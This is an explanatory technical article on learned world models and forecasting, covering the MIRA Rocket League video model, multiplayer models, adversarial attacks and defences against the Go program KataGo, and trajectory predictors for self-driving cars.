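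The network also receives past frames, which can be clean or noisy during training. Teacher forcing, the older method, uses real, clean frames. In a rollout, however, a network trained this way works from its own predictions, which contain slight errors that were absent from its training data.

Diffusion forcing, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives every frame in a training clip its own random τ. One frame may be clean, the next slightly noisy and the one after that almost pure noise. Training on these damaged frames better prepares the network for its own imperfect frames in a rollout. If the edge of a car comes out slightly blurred, a network trained only on sharp frames may copy the blur and add to it. Diffusion forcing trains the network to draw sharp cars from much worse input.

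Random noise is an imperfect substitute for prediction errors, though. If a rollout wrongly shows the ball rolling left, the frame can still be sharp, with no visible error for the network to correct. Diffusion forcing pulls a rollout back towards frames that look like Rocket League, but these may differ from the frames the real game would have produced.

The main measure of image quality in these experiments is gFID, the Fréchet Inception distance between generated and real frames. An image-recognition network turns each frame into a list of features. Let m and C be the mean and covariance of these features over the real frames, and m' and C' the same for the generated frames. Then

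FID = |m − m'|² + Tr(C + C' − 2(CC')^(1/2)),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. The distance is zero when both sets have the same mean and covariance, and lower is better.

Hu and colleagues trained one model with teacher forcing and one with diffusion forcing. Four seconds into a rollout, the length of a training clip, gFID was 32.5 with teacher forcing and 10.7 with diffusion forcing. A related measure for short clips, which also detects unnatural motion, was 944 and 163, respectively. Over five-minute rollouts, gFID stayed low and flat with diffusion forcing and was about ten times higher with teacher forcing.

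Part of this difference may instead arise because diffusion forcing trains the network on every frame of a clip, whereas teacher forcing trains it on only one predicted frame, so the same number of steps provides more to learn from. Both models, like the others that Hu and colleagues tracked for five minutes, had only one billion parameters and generated a single player's view. Hu and colleagues also report observing that MIRA's rollouts can run for hours without collapsing, but they did not measure this.

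A flat gFID is also weak evidence that a forecast is correct. gFID compares two collections of frames and does not measure whether each generated frame matches what really happened next. A rollout in which the wrong team scores can have an excellent gFID. The distance between a rollout and the real match can therefore keep growing, as in the error bound discussed earlier, while gFID stays the same.

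The compressed space in which MIRA predicts also limits drift. Two models that predicted pixels directly had gFIDs of 105 and 81 at four seconds. When Hu and colleagues trained the image network from scratch instead of using DINOv3, the decoder reproduced real video more accurately, but gFID in rollouts doubled to 22.5 and drift over five minutes was 1.7 times as large. They attribute DINOv3's advantage to its smoothness, meaning that similar situations have similar compressed frames, so a slightly wrong prediction still describes a possible situation. Their experiments fit this explanation but don't test it separately.

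### People at the controls

The bot Nexto makes about 390 key actions a minute in Rocket League, with little variation. In about 5,000 hours of video clips shared by human players, people mostly make fewer than 350 a minute, and their rate varies from almost none to short bursts of activity. Hu and colleagues measured this difference, but they based their conclusion that MIRA stays responsive and coherent under human control on watching people play the demo. Their automatic test of whether the model responds correctly to key presses used recorded bot play.

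They also observed that when all four cars are motionless and nobody presses a key, the cars stay where they are. They take this as evidence that MIRA has learned that a car moves only when something acts on it. They state that this scene never appears in the data, but their training clips include kickoff countdowns, during which Rocket League holds the cars in place. MIRA has therefore probably learned from motionless cars at kickoff positions, though motionless cars elsewhere on the pitch would still be new.

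Data that Hu and colleagues have already published would allow a better test. In the last five days of recording, they sometimes replaced a bot's keys with random ones or with none at all. They left these matches, 2,456 hours in total, out of the training data. In 73 of them, each of the four cars had periods without any input. One could start a MIRA rollout during such a period and compare how far the cars and the ball move in the rollout with how far they moved in the recorded match. The paper does not report this comparison.

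The third observation is that MIRA restores views that break down, although nobody trained it to do so. If a player sits still inside the goal, that player's view can stop matching the other three and turn into noise, but it recovers within moments. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a rollout that they deliberately drove into unfamiliar situations until all four views broke down. The views matched again at a goal replay, and the players then reappeared at a kickoff.

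MIRA had returned to a valid match, but not to the situation before the breakdown. Goal replays and kickoffs occur in nearly every match and look much alike, which may be why the model generates them after a breakdown. This hardly matters in a demo, but a planner relying on the rollout would prepare for a kickoff while the real player was still in the goal.

### Bot habits that became part of the physics

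When nobody touches the ball for a while, it tends to start rolling towards a goal. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which the ball rarely rests. That alone doesn't explain why idle cars stay still and an idle ball doesn't. One possible reason is that MIRA receives the keys that control the cars as input, and the data contain millions of frames that show what those keys do, whereas no keys control the ball directly. The ball lies still mainly just before a kickoff, and a car then hits it within seconds, so a model can easily learn that a still ball is about to move.

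MIRA also makes an error at kickoff. Nexto opens almost every match by boosting towards the ball, and in the demo the car sometimes does the same when the player hasn't pressed the boost key. MIRA receives the key as an input, but that can't separate the key's effect from the kickoff's if the two nearly always occur together. Suppose Nexto presses boost in 998 of 1,000 kickoffs. If one model predicts a boost only when the key is pressed and another predicts a boost at every kickoff, only two kickoffs show that the second model is wrong.

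In about forty minutes of human play (some 48,000 frames), Hu and colleagues counted about 80 boosts and 30 jumps that nobody had commanded. That is about one error every 22 seconds for a single car, although most frames have none and they describe MIRA's failures as rare. If the errors were spread evenly, more than a third of ten-second rollouts would contain at least one.

To measure more systematically how well generated video follows the players' key presses, the team trained a classifier to detect from video which keys a player was pressing. They ran it on generated video and on real video that had passed through MIRA's compression and decoding. The action recoverability ratio is the classifier's average precision on the generated video divided by its average precision on the real video. A ratio of 1 means the keys are as easy to recognise in the generated video as in the real one. The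 one-billion-parameter baseline had a ratio of 0.91. Ranking different models by this ratio gave almost exactly the same order as human ratings did.

Across the nine keys, the ratio rises with how often a key appears in the training data (a correlation of 0.82). The model responds almost perfectly to common keys and worst to those for reversing and rolling in the air. Neither action is rare. In held-out bot video, reverse was down at some point in 20% of 0.4-second windows, compared with 83% for forward. If the model responds imperfectly to a key used in a fifth of windows, it will probably do worse on events that occur once in many hours. But nine keys are a small sample, and some may be harder to model regardless of frequency.

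Other errors come from MIRA's short memory, which covers only two seconds. In one rollout, the match clock read 4:54, 4:53, 4:53, 4:54 and 4:53 at one-second intervals. A full goal replay lasts longer than two seconds, so the rollout can lose track of it and stall. Collecting more varied matches would not lengthen the memory.

### The case for more data and larger models

To test the effect of more data, Hu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter, single-player model on random subsets of the recordings. Every run had 100,000 training steps, so the model repeated smaller subsets more often, about 18 times for the 100-hour subset. Even with the largest subset, it saw only about 2,000 hours of different play. With less than about 50 hours, both image quality and obedience collapsed. Above that, gFID soon levelled off, while the action recoverability ratio kept rising.

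The same pattern appears within a single training run. The model learns to draw realistic frames early, and most of the remaining training goes into learning to respond correctly to key presses. Anyone who judged the model by how realistic its frames look would therefore conclude too early that more data and training had stopped helping.

The team trained five multiplayer models, from 100 million to five billion parameters. Image quality improved with size, although the two largest models were about equal. The team also used a simple linear formula to estimate the ball's position from each model's internal features. With fifty times as many parameters, the error fell by about a third, from 2,130 to 1,448 game units (about 21 to 14 metres on a pitch roughly 100 metres long). The largest part of this improvement came between 100 and 300 million parameters. The formula may miss information that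 the network stores in a more complicated form, so these errors don't directly measure how well MIRA forecasts the ball.

These results are evidence that scale helps a model follow familiar commands in familiar situations, but much weaker evidence that scale will fix the errors that appear when people play. All the subsets and test recordings came from Nexto's matches. The paper doesn't compare uncommanded boosts or rolling balls across model sizes, but uncommanded actions and rolling balls remained in a five-billion-parameter model trained on the full set of recordings. That model's training stopped far short of its scheduled maximum, so longer training might still remove some of these errors.

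More recordings would add examples of rare events, but not of events the bots never produce. If the ball comes to rest once in every 100 hours, 10,000 hours contain about 100 examples, and 100,000 hours would contain about 1,000. But if Nexto never sits still in the goal, recording it for ten times as long would still produce no examples of that.

Different data could help more than additional data of the same kind. The recordings with random or missing keys would show the model many more idle cars and probably more resting balls. But they would do little to separate the kickoff from the boost, because even the disturbed players began each round under Nexto's control. That would take recordings of players who don't boost at kickoff.

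### From two players to four

Adding players changes the forecasting problem even if each player behaves as before. MIRA can't accept a fifth player without changes, because it arranges the four views in a fixed grid and gives each player's keys a fixed place in its input. In *Gamma-World*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) describe a model designed to be more flexible, which they trained on pairs of Minecraft players and then ran with four.

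A network that processes several players at once needs a label to tell it which data belong to whom. If the labels were the numbers 1 to 4, players 1 and 4 would be three times as far apart as players 1 and 2. A network trained only with players 1 and 2 would never have encountered that distance. Gamma-World instead uses the corners of a regular simplex, a shape in which all corners are equally far apart, such as an equilateral triangle or a tetrahedron. With V corners at distance 1 from the centre, any two are separated by

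√(2V / (V − 1)),

or about 1.63 for a tetrahedron. The network applies these labels as rotations of its internal features, in the same way as it marks positions in space and time.

At each training step, Liu and colleagues randomly assign two of the tetrahedron's four corners to the two players. All six possible pairs occur during training, so the network has been trained on every pair of corners in a four-player rollout, but never on all four together. It uses the same component to process every player's actions, so adding a player requires no new parameters.

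The players' data interact only through eight "hub" elements per compressed frame, which collect information from each player's part of the network and pass it on. The computation for this exchange therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of players, whereas with direct interaction it would grow sixteenfold in going from two to eight players. In the team's tests, the hub hardly changed image quality, with an FID of 30.2 compared with 29.6 for direct interaction.

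Example frames are the only evidence that the model works with four players. Liu and colleagues measured speed with up to eight players, but they give no separate accuracy figures for four. The trained model can't handle more than four players because it was trained with only four corners. The space reserved for the labels could hold 17, but using them would require training with a larger set of corners.

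A model that has seen pairs of players in training may not predict three players correctly if three can do something together that no two can. Suppose two Minecraft players can always walk past each other in a corridor, but a third can block the way. A model trained only on pairs has never seen a blocked corridor. It may still predict one correctly if it has learned how bodies take up space, but example frames alone are weak evidence that it has.

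### Khora: a table of players and a separate renderer

In *Population-Scalable Multi-Agent World Modeling Across Scene Geometries*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Gamma-World and MIRA on the shooting game Counter-Strike to compare them with their own model, Khora. They used separate trained versions of MIRA for two and four players, but the same version of Gamma-World for both. Gamma-World's FID was 53.9 with two players and 55.9 with four.

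Doubling the number of players thus worsened the results only slightly, but Gamma-World already did badly with two. Khora's FID was 7.7 with two players and 8.0 with four. The comparison between the models isn't entirely even, because Gamma-World started each rollout from one real frame and Khora from 13.

Khora separates what happens in the game from how it looks to each player. It keeps a shared table with one row for each player, which records position, orientation and other attributes. At each step, it updates the position p_t of a player who takes action a_t by

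p_(t+1) = K(p_t, a_t) + Δ.

K is the known effect of the action, such as a step forward or a turn. Δ is a learned correction for collisions, terrain and the other players. Khora then projects the table and a three-dimensional model of the map into each player's camera view. This produces a picture whose size doesn't depend on the number of players, and a neural network turns it into a realistic frame. Adding a player requires another row in the table and another view to draw, but no retraining.

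Zhao and colleagues trained Khora on 412 hours of player video from a single map, in segments with two to four views, and tested its images with up to eight. Average pixel-by-pixel accuracy was as good with eight views as with two or four. FID rose to 27.0, but that test had only 159 cases instead of 10,000, and FID tends to be higher in small samples. When the team increased the number of players to 80, with each view on its own processor, the time per step rose only from 107 to 117 milliseconds. These tests show that Khora can draw many views quickly, but not whether 80 players would move and collide correctly.

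The test closest to this question checked whether a second player appeared in the right place in the first player's view. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Khora scored 0.90, MIRA 0.45 and Gamma-World 0.02. But Khora was given the players' recorded movements and only had to draw the players in the right place, whereas MIRA had to work out their positions from the earlier frames and the keys pressed. Zhao and colleagues state that the test evaluates rendering rather than the prediction of future states, and that motion, collisions and the consequences of actions are among the things that need broader evaluation.

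They argue that the rules of a physical world don't depend on how many agents inhabit it, which is a good reason to use the same K for every player. The learned correction Δ is less certain to carry over to larger matches, because the training matches had at most ten players. Ten players form 45 pairs that might collide, and 80 form 3,160. On the same map, crowds would form in doorways where the training data show only one or two people, and an error in Δ that hardly mattered with ten players could affect most of the 80 at once.

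Players may also behave differently depending on how many of them there are. Someone who would run across an open square with nine others on the map may stay under cover with 79 others. Khora, Gamma-World and MIRA take the players' actions as input, so they would not predict this change. One could test a model's predictions of the physics alone by recording matches with four, ten and twenty players, giving the model the starting positions and every player's key presses, and measuring how far its predicted positions are from the recorded ones.

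## Go: an opponent who leads a strong program into unfamiliar positions

MIRA learned Rocket League's physics from video and got parts of it wrong. A Go program can't make that kind of mistake because its programmers give it the exact rules, so it can compute the position after any move with certainty. It still has to estimate what the opponent will do and who will win, and its forecast can be wrong only in those estimates.

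In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it against correct play. Much of the skill of Go is judging whether a group is alive long before the fighting settles it.

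### How KataGo estimates who will win

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, is an open-source Go program far stronger than any human in ordinary play. The two main outputs of its neural network are a policy, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. Monte Carlo tree search combines them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works.

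Each step of the search, called a visit, starts at the current position and follows moves that the search has already examined until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. On its own turns, KataGo follows the move c with the highest

V(c) + α × π(c) × √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

V(c) is the average value of the positions examined after c, and π(c) is the probability that the policy output assigns to c. N is the number of visits to the position so far, n(c) is the number of those that went through c, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the search follows the move that looks worst for KataGo. When the search reaches its visit limit, KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

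The policy output thus largely decides which moves the search examines. Suppose α = 1 and the search has made 4,096 visits. The second term is then 12.8 for an untried move with a policy probability of 20%, but only 0.064 for one with 0.1%. The search may never try the 0.1% move, even if it would save the game. The same network also supplies the values throughout the search. If it rates a doomed group as safe until two moves before its capture, and the capture is thirty moves away, a search that looks ten moves ahead will not reveal the danger.

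KataGo learns by self-play. Its value output learns to predict which side won, and its policy output learns to imitate the search results. The value is therefore a forecast of how the game would end if KataGo played both sides, learned from positions that KataGo tends to reach against itself.

Self-play rarely produces ring-shaped groups. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of later work on these weaknesses, KataGo's developer explains that fights around a ring can differ in an enormous number of ways, depending on the ring's size, its liberties, the state of the stones inside it, whether it is racing to capture another group, and other factors. Self-play covers ordinary fights well enough, but the network applies little of what it learns from them to rings.

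### A program trained only to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues searched for weaknesses in KataGo automatically, by training a second program to beat it. The second program learned an adversarial policy, which is a way of playing that makes a particular opponent do badly, whether or not it works against anyone else. This adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights, and KataGo stayed fixed throughout.

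The adversary's network started from random weights and was much smaller than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40. It learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. When its search reached one of KataGo's turns, it drew the move from KataGo's policy output. It therefore had an accurate model of how KataGo plays without search, while KataGo's search modeled its opponent as playing much like KataGo. A random network would have lost every game to the full program, so the team first trained the adversary against early versions of KataGo. Once the adversary won often enough, they moved it to later versions and then increased the amount of search KataGo used.

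The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules used here, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained enemy stones, even ones that could not have survived. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when doing so could change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

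The researchers trained another adversary against the patched program, and this adversary learned the cyclic attack. The adversary places a small group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when KataGo can no longer save the ring.

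| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | original | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large for that. More search helps, but slowly. The team estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

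Amateurs easily beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. The stones inside the ring have few liberties, so a person captures them before the ring is in danger. Training never required the adversary to handle this, since it had only played KataGo. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits didn't improve its results, which suggests that it wins through KataGo's blunder rather than by reading further ahead.

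### People and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert Go player, learned the attack from the adversary's game records. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack on several programs, including FineArt, whose network is not public.

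The adversary transferred much less well. With no further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Even these rates are striking for a player that loses to amateurs. The adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves, so its predictions were often wrong against these programs. Pelrine, who could adjust as he played, beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. The programs apparently share the weakness, but a fixed way of exploiting it depends on how one particular program plays.

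### Inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside KataGo. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with the ring broken. The network processes a position in layers, each with many channels, which are maps of numbers covering the board. The numbers for the two positions were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26.

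The team then ran the ring position through a later version of KataGo that had been trained on such positions. Compared with the older version, its values in those channels had shifted much as they did when the ring was broken. Training on rings had apparently changed a small part of the network that responds to closed rings. The comparison can't establish that these channels cause the blunder. Testing that would require altering them directly and checking whether KataGo then saves the ring.

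### Practising on known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the KataGo network of May 2023, playing without search, won 94.1% of games against the adversary that had prompted this change. But after the adversary had trained against the improved networks, it won 47% of its games against the same network using 4,096 visits of search.

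*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more training would help, along with two other defences. By December 2023, KataGo had trained on cyclic positions for a year, and their share of its training games had risen to a few tenths of a percent. A new cyclic adversary still won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 27% when it used 65,536. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack to the training in February 2024. Another adversary then beat the May 2024 network with a larger, oblong ring.

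The team also found a different weakness, the "gift attack". Go has a "superko" rule that forbids moves that recreate an earlier position. In the attack, KataGo gives up two stones in a shape where it could normally recapture one immediately. The adversary has arranged the game so that superko forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

KataGo's search applies the superko rule exactly, and its network receives a map of the moves that the rule forbids. But the developer found that the network's predictions in these positions don't change under a different version of the rule. His explanation is that the rule almost never matters and that the same shape is harmless in ordinary games. A program can therefore apply every rule correctly in its search and still estimate outcomes as if one of them didn't exist. This error is only two or three moves deep, so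 search corrects it more easily than it corrects misjudged rings.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next trained KataGo and an adversary in turn. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo reliably beat nearly all the earlier adversaries if it had at least 16 visits per move. But the last adversary won 59% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

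The team also trained an adversary without letting it play any of the intermediate versions, starting from an early program that didn't yet use rings. It rediscovered the cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits its win rate fell to 4%, and more training didn't help. The nine rounds of defence had therefore made KataGo harder to beat when it searched more, but weaker in ordinary play. With both sides at 4,096 visits, the undefended 2022 version won 66% of its games against the defended one.

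The table lists the main results against newly trained adversaries, with the original attack for comparison. The last column gives the computation used to train the adversary, including any older adversary it started from, as a percentage of the computation used to train its target.

| Target | Attack | Target's visits | Adversary's win rate | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
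| KataGo, May 2023 | adapted cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | new cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | new cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | large ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
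| After nine rounds | separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wang and colleagues put the figure in the first row at 14%, because they estimated that KataGo took less compute to train. The adversaries differ as well as the targets, so the rise from 47% to 75% at 4,096 visits doesn't mean that KataGo became easier to attack between 2023 and 2024.

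### Replacing the network

The last defence Tseng and colleagues tested was to use a transformer in place of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive, and that this method might fail on large groups. A transformer can relate any point on the board directly to any other.

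The team trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network developed for images. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. An adapted adversary won 78% of games against it even when the program used twice as many visits, so the weakness isn't specific to convolutional networks. The adversary used over four times as much computation as its target, which had trained only briefly, so the result doesn't show that transformers can be attacked with little computation.

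Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, provide some evidence that self-play is not the whole explanation. They trained a convolutional network on a million human games and tested it on positions from 24 recorded games of the original cyclic attack. The attack's measured probability of success was 70% against this network and 24% against a similar one with some transformer layers. Human players rarely build large rings either, so human games and self-play games may both contain too few of them. The lower figure is encouraging, but the recorded positions come from an adversary that trained against a different program. KataGo had also learned to beat that adversary before a new one succeeded.

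### Go programs in 2026

KataGo's release notes for May 2026 list experimental support for training transformers, and the project released transformer networks that summer. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that in ordinary games these networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Published tests with newly trained adversaries appear to cover networks only up to May 2024, and given the vision transformer's results, there is no good reason to assume that the new networks are safe from such adversaries.

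The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won two games out of three against KataGo in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. Press accounts of the games mention no rings, so he apparently didn't use the cyclic attack. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with that handicap. By contrast, Pelrine, a much weaker player who knew about rings, could give an older version of KataGo a nine-stone head start and still win.

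The broadcast's forecasts also went wrong. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, they gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start, although he had never beaten a comparable program in practice with a two-stone head start. He lost the first game. That figure may be right for a game between two strong programs, but Shin had to protect his lead against one himself.

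A good player can also deliberately make the position unfamiliar. Shin said that KataGo's unusual second move in the first game probably lost it a point but made a month of his preparation useless (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). In the second game, a standard sequence of more than 50 moves settled a quarter of the board and left less room for surprises. International Business Times reports that Shin chose this sequence, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes it as KataGo's opening.

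### When the opponent chooses the position

Let d(s) be how often self-play reaches position s, and e(s) the error of the program's forecast there. Training reduces the average error,

Σ_s d(s) × e(s).

Suppose one self-play position in 100,000 contains a ring, and the program's forecast is wrong in every one of them. These errors add only 0.001 percentage points to the average error rate, so the program can improve for years without fixing them. But an opponent who can create a ring in 97 games out of 100 makes the program face the error in all 97. The average was correct for games between copies of the program, but it doesn't apply to games against this opponent.

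An idealised form of self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so actual training falls far short of that ideal.

Low average error is less reassuring when an opponent can look for a program's weaknesses. A car meets icy roads by chance, and a StarCraft teammate has no reason to look for weaknesses. But even a hostile opponent has to find the bad positions and reach them by legal moves, so low average error did protect KataGo while its weaknesses were unknown. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. The simple attacks that the team wrote by hand mostly failed too.

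Regular updates may not be enough to protect a Go program, because most of the computation needed to train an adversary is needed only once. The original cyclic adversary took 2,223 days of computation on one graphics processor, against a target that never changed. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network started from the one trained against the May 2023 network and needed only about 290 more processor-days, less than 1% of what its target's training had used. Pelrine, a human player, needed game records and practice to use the attack.

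Some searches for weaknesses don't train an adversary. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (December 2025) presents MADRID, which varies the situations a multi-agent policy faces to find ones where it fails. An opponent would still have to bring those situations about. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes an attacker for models that learned a game's rules from examples. The attacker picks the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply.

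Defences narrow the range of attacks that work, and search stops some of the rest, as the fall from 81% to 4% shows. Search therefore helps a defender with enough computation for thousands of visits per move. Learning to resist a known attack also takes relatively little computation. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much, so Tseng and colleagues propose developing faster attack methods and training against many more variants. Whether that would be enough depends on whether the network eventually learns something general about rings. After nine rounds, it still lost to variants that differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it, and people find all these variants about equally easy to handle.

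## Road traffic: trajectory predictors tested on new places and new combinations

A self-driving car encounters roads and traffic that its training data didn't cover. To plan a safe move, it needs a forecast of where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. A program called a trajectory predictor makes this forecast from a map and from everyone's movements over the last one to five seconds.

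In the standard benchmarks, a trajectory predictor doesn't receive anyone's planned actions, not even those of its own car. It therefore learns induced dynamics, so its forecasts can go wrong when the roads, the mix of road users or their driving habits change.

### Scoring several possible paths

A car approaching a junction may turn or go straight on, so a predictor usually outputs six paths, each with a probability. The usual error measures, which Yao (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, defines, compare the best of these paths with what the car really did. Let e_k(t) be the distance between path k and the recorded position at step t, and let T be the last step. For one road user,

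minADE = min_k [e_k(1) + … + e_k(T)] / T,

minFDE = min_k e_k(T).

The names stand for minimum average displacement error and minimum final displacement error. Researchers average both over all the road users they score.

Suppose a predictor outputs two paths for a car. At three successive steps, path A is off by 1, 2 and 6 metres, and path B by 3, 4 and 5 metres. The minADE is 3 metres because path A has the lower average error, and the minFDE is 5 metres because path B has the lower error at the last step.

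A low score means one of the predicted paths was close to the true one, but the car has to act before it is clear which one. A variant called Brier-FDE therefore adds a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability the predictor gave to the closest path.

These measures also score each road user separately. Suppose two cars reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and a predictor outputs two possible futures, one in which both cars cross at once and one in which both wait. If one car actually crosses while the other waits, minADE takes each car's path from whichever future fits it and gives an error of zero, even though neither future happened and one is a collision. A stricter measure, minSADE, picks one future for the whole scene. The results below use the more lenient measures.

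### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Prediction competitions normally take training and test data from the same dataset, so both share the same sensors, map format and cities. Yao compared two leading predictors, Forecast-MAE (FMAE) and QCNet, that were trained on Argoverse 2, a dataset of recordings from six cities, and tested on Waymo's recordings. To remove differences in format, Yao kept only the map features available in both datasets and tested only the first 4.1 seconds of each forecast.

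FMAE and QCNet had similar errors on familiar data. On the Waymo data, FMAE's error rose by 76.3% and QCNet's by 45.8%. If their errors on familiar data were equal, FMAE's error on Waymo was about a fifth higher than QCNet's. A competition on Argoverse alone would not have shown this difference.

These increases come partly from a failure to generalise and partly from Waymo's deliberate selection of road users who turn or change speed. Their paths are harder for any predictor to forecast. This selection doesn't easily explain why FMAE lost more accuracy than QCNet, since both were tested on the same road users. FMAE may have lost more because it describes each scene from the position of one chosen road user and predicts several paths only for that one. QCNet does this for every road user, so it trains on more varied examples from the same recordings. But the two networks also differ in other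 ways.

Yao's own predictor, Everything Polynomial, is meant to transfer better because it uses a simpler description of motion. Most predictors receive a path as a list of points, and the spacing and noise of those points depend on the dataset. Yao estimates that the position noise for a car 20 metres away is more than twice as large in Argoverse 2 as in Waymo's data. The predictor replaces each list with a smooth curve

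c(τ) = Σ_n φ_n(τ) × w_n,

where τ runs from 0 to 1 along the path. The φ_n are fixed polynomials, and the w_n are "control points" that set the curve's shape. Five seconds of movement at ten positions a second takes 100 numbers to describe, while a fifth-degree curve needs only six control points, or 12 numbers.

A sixth-degree curve loses little real movement, fitting eight seconds of a Waymo car's path with an average error of 3.7 cm along the direction of travel and 1.6 cm across it. But it removes much of the jitter that a network could otherwise learn as real motion. Yao reports accuracy close to that of the best predictors on familiar data and a substantial improvement on unfamiliar data. This remedy deals mainly with how datasets record roads and motion. It gives the predictor no information about whether drivers in a new city yield less often.

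### Motion equations and "causal" features

Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, build some physics into the predictor. A car at position (x, y) with speed v and heading θ moves according to

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ.

A network learns how v and θ change, and the equations turn this into a first draft of each path. In the draft, a car moves only in the direction it faces. Further layers of the network then adjust the draft to the map and the traffic, so the final path doesn't have to follow the equations exactly.

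The causal part of the method concerns the map, which the network represents as a list of features. During training, the team replaces half of these features with random noise and penalises the predictor if its forecast changes. This trains the predictor to rely on the other half, which is supposed to hold what cities have in common, such as how roads connect.

The team trained this predictor on nuPlan recordings from Pittsburgh and tested it on nuScenes, which was collected in Boston and Singapore. Its minADE was 0.897 metres, compared with 1.036 for Wayformer, the next best. In a separate comparison, removing the equations raised the error by 0.157 metres, and removing the treatment of the map raised it slightly more, so both parts seem to help.

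When the models were trained on a tenth of Waymo's scenes and tested on nuPlan, the advantage was only 0.720 to 0.745. Zong and colleagues suggest that ordinary predictors may learn transferable patterns when they have enough data, the same argument for scale that came up with Rocket League. But the test data also changed between the two experiments, so they can't show how much the training data mattered. Zong and colleagues report no results on familiar data, so it is unclear whether the method reduces accuracy there.

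### Rules that a person can read

A predictor can also be a short program instead of a neural network. In *TRAJEVO*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2025) had a language model write such programs to predict pedestrians' paths. Their system, TrajEvo, runs each program on recorded paths and keeps a record of the best ones. The language model then combines or modifies good programs, using notes on which of their forecasts worked. The program chosen at the end runs without the language model.

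One of the resulting programs makes 20 forecasts for each pedestrian. Ten extend the pedestrian's recent average velocity with random variation, and five add rotations to produce curved paths. Three steer away from the recent paths of other people, and two assume that the pedestrian slows down. An engineer can read these rules and see when they would fail, for instance if a crowd squeezes through a gate.

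TrajEvo's programs evolved on four sets of recordings and then forecast a fifth from the same collection. Their average error (minADE over 20 paths) was 0.35 metres, 75% higher than the 0.20 of MoFlow, the best neural network. On a separate dataset that none of the methods had seen, TrajEvo's error was 12.59 pixels, 13% lower than the 14.55 of EigenTrajectory, the best neural network there. The paper's introduction gives this reduction as more than 20%.

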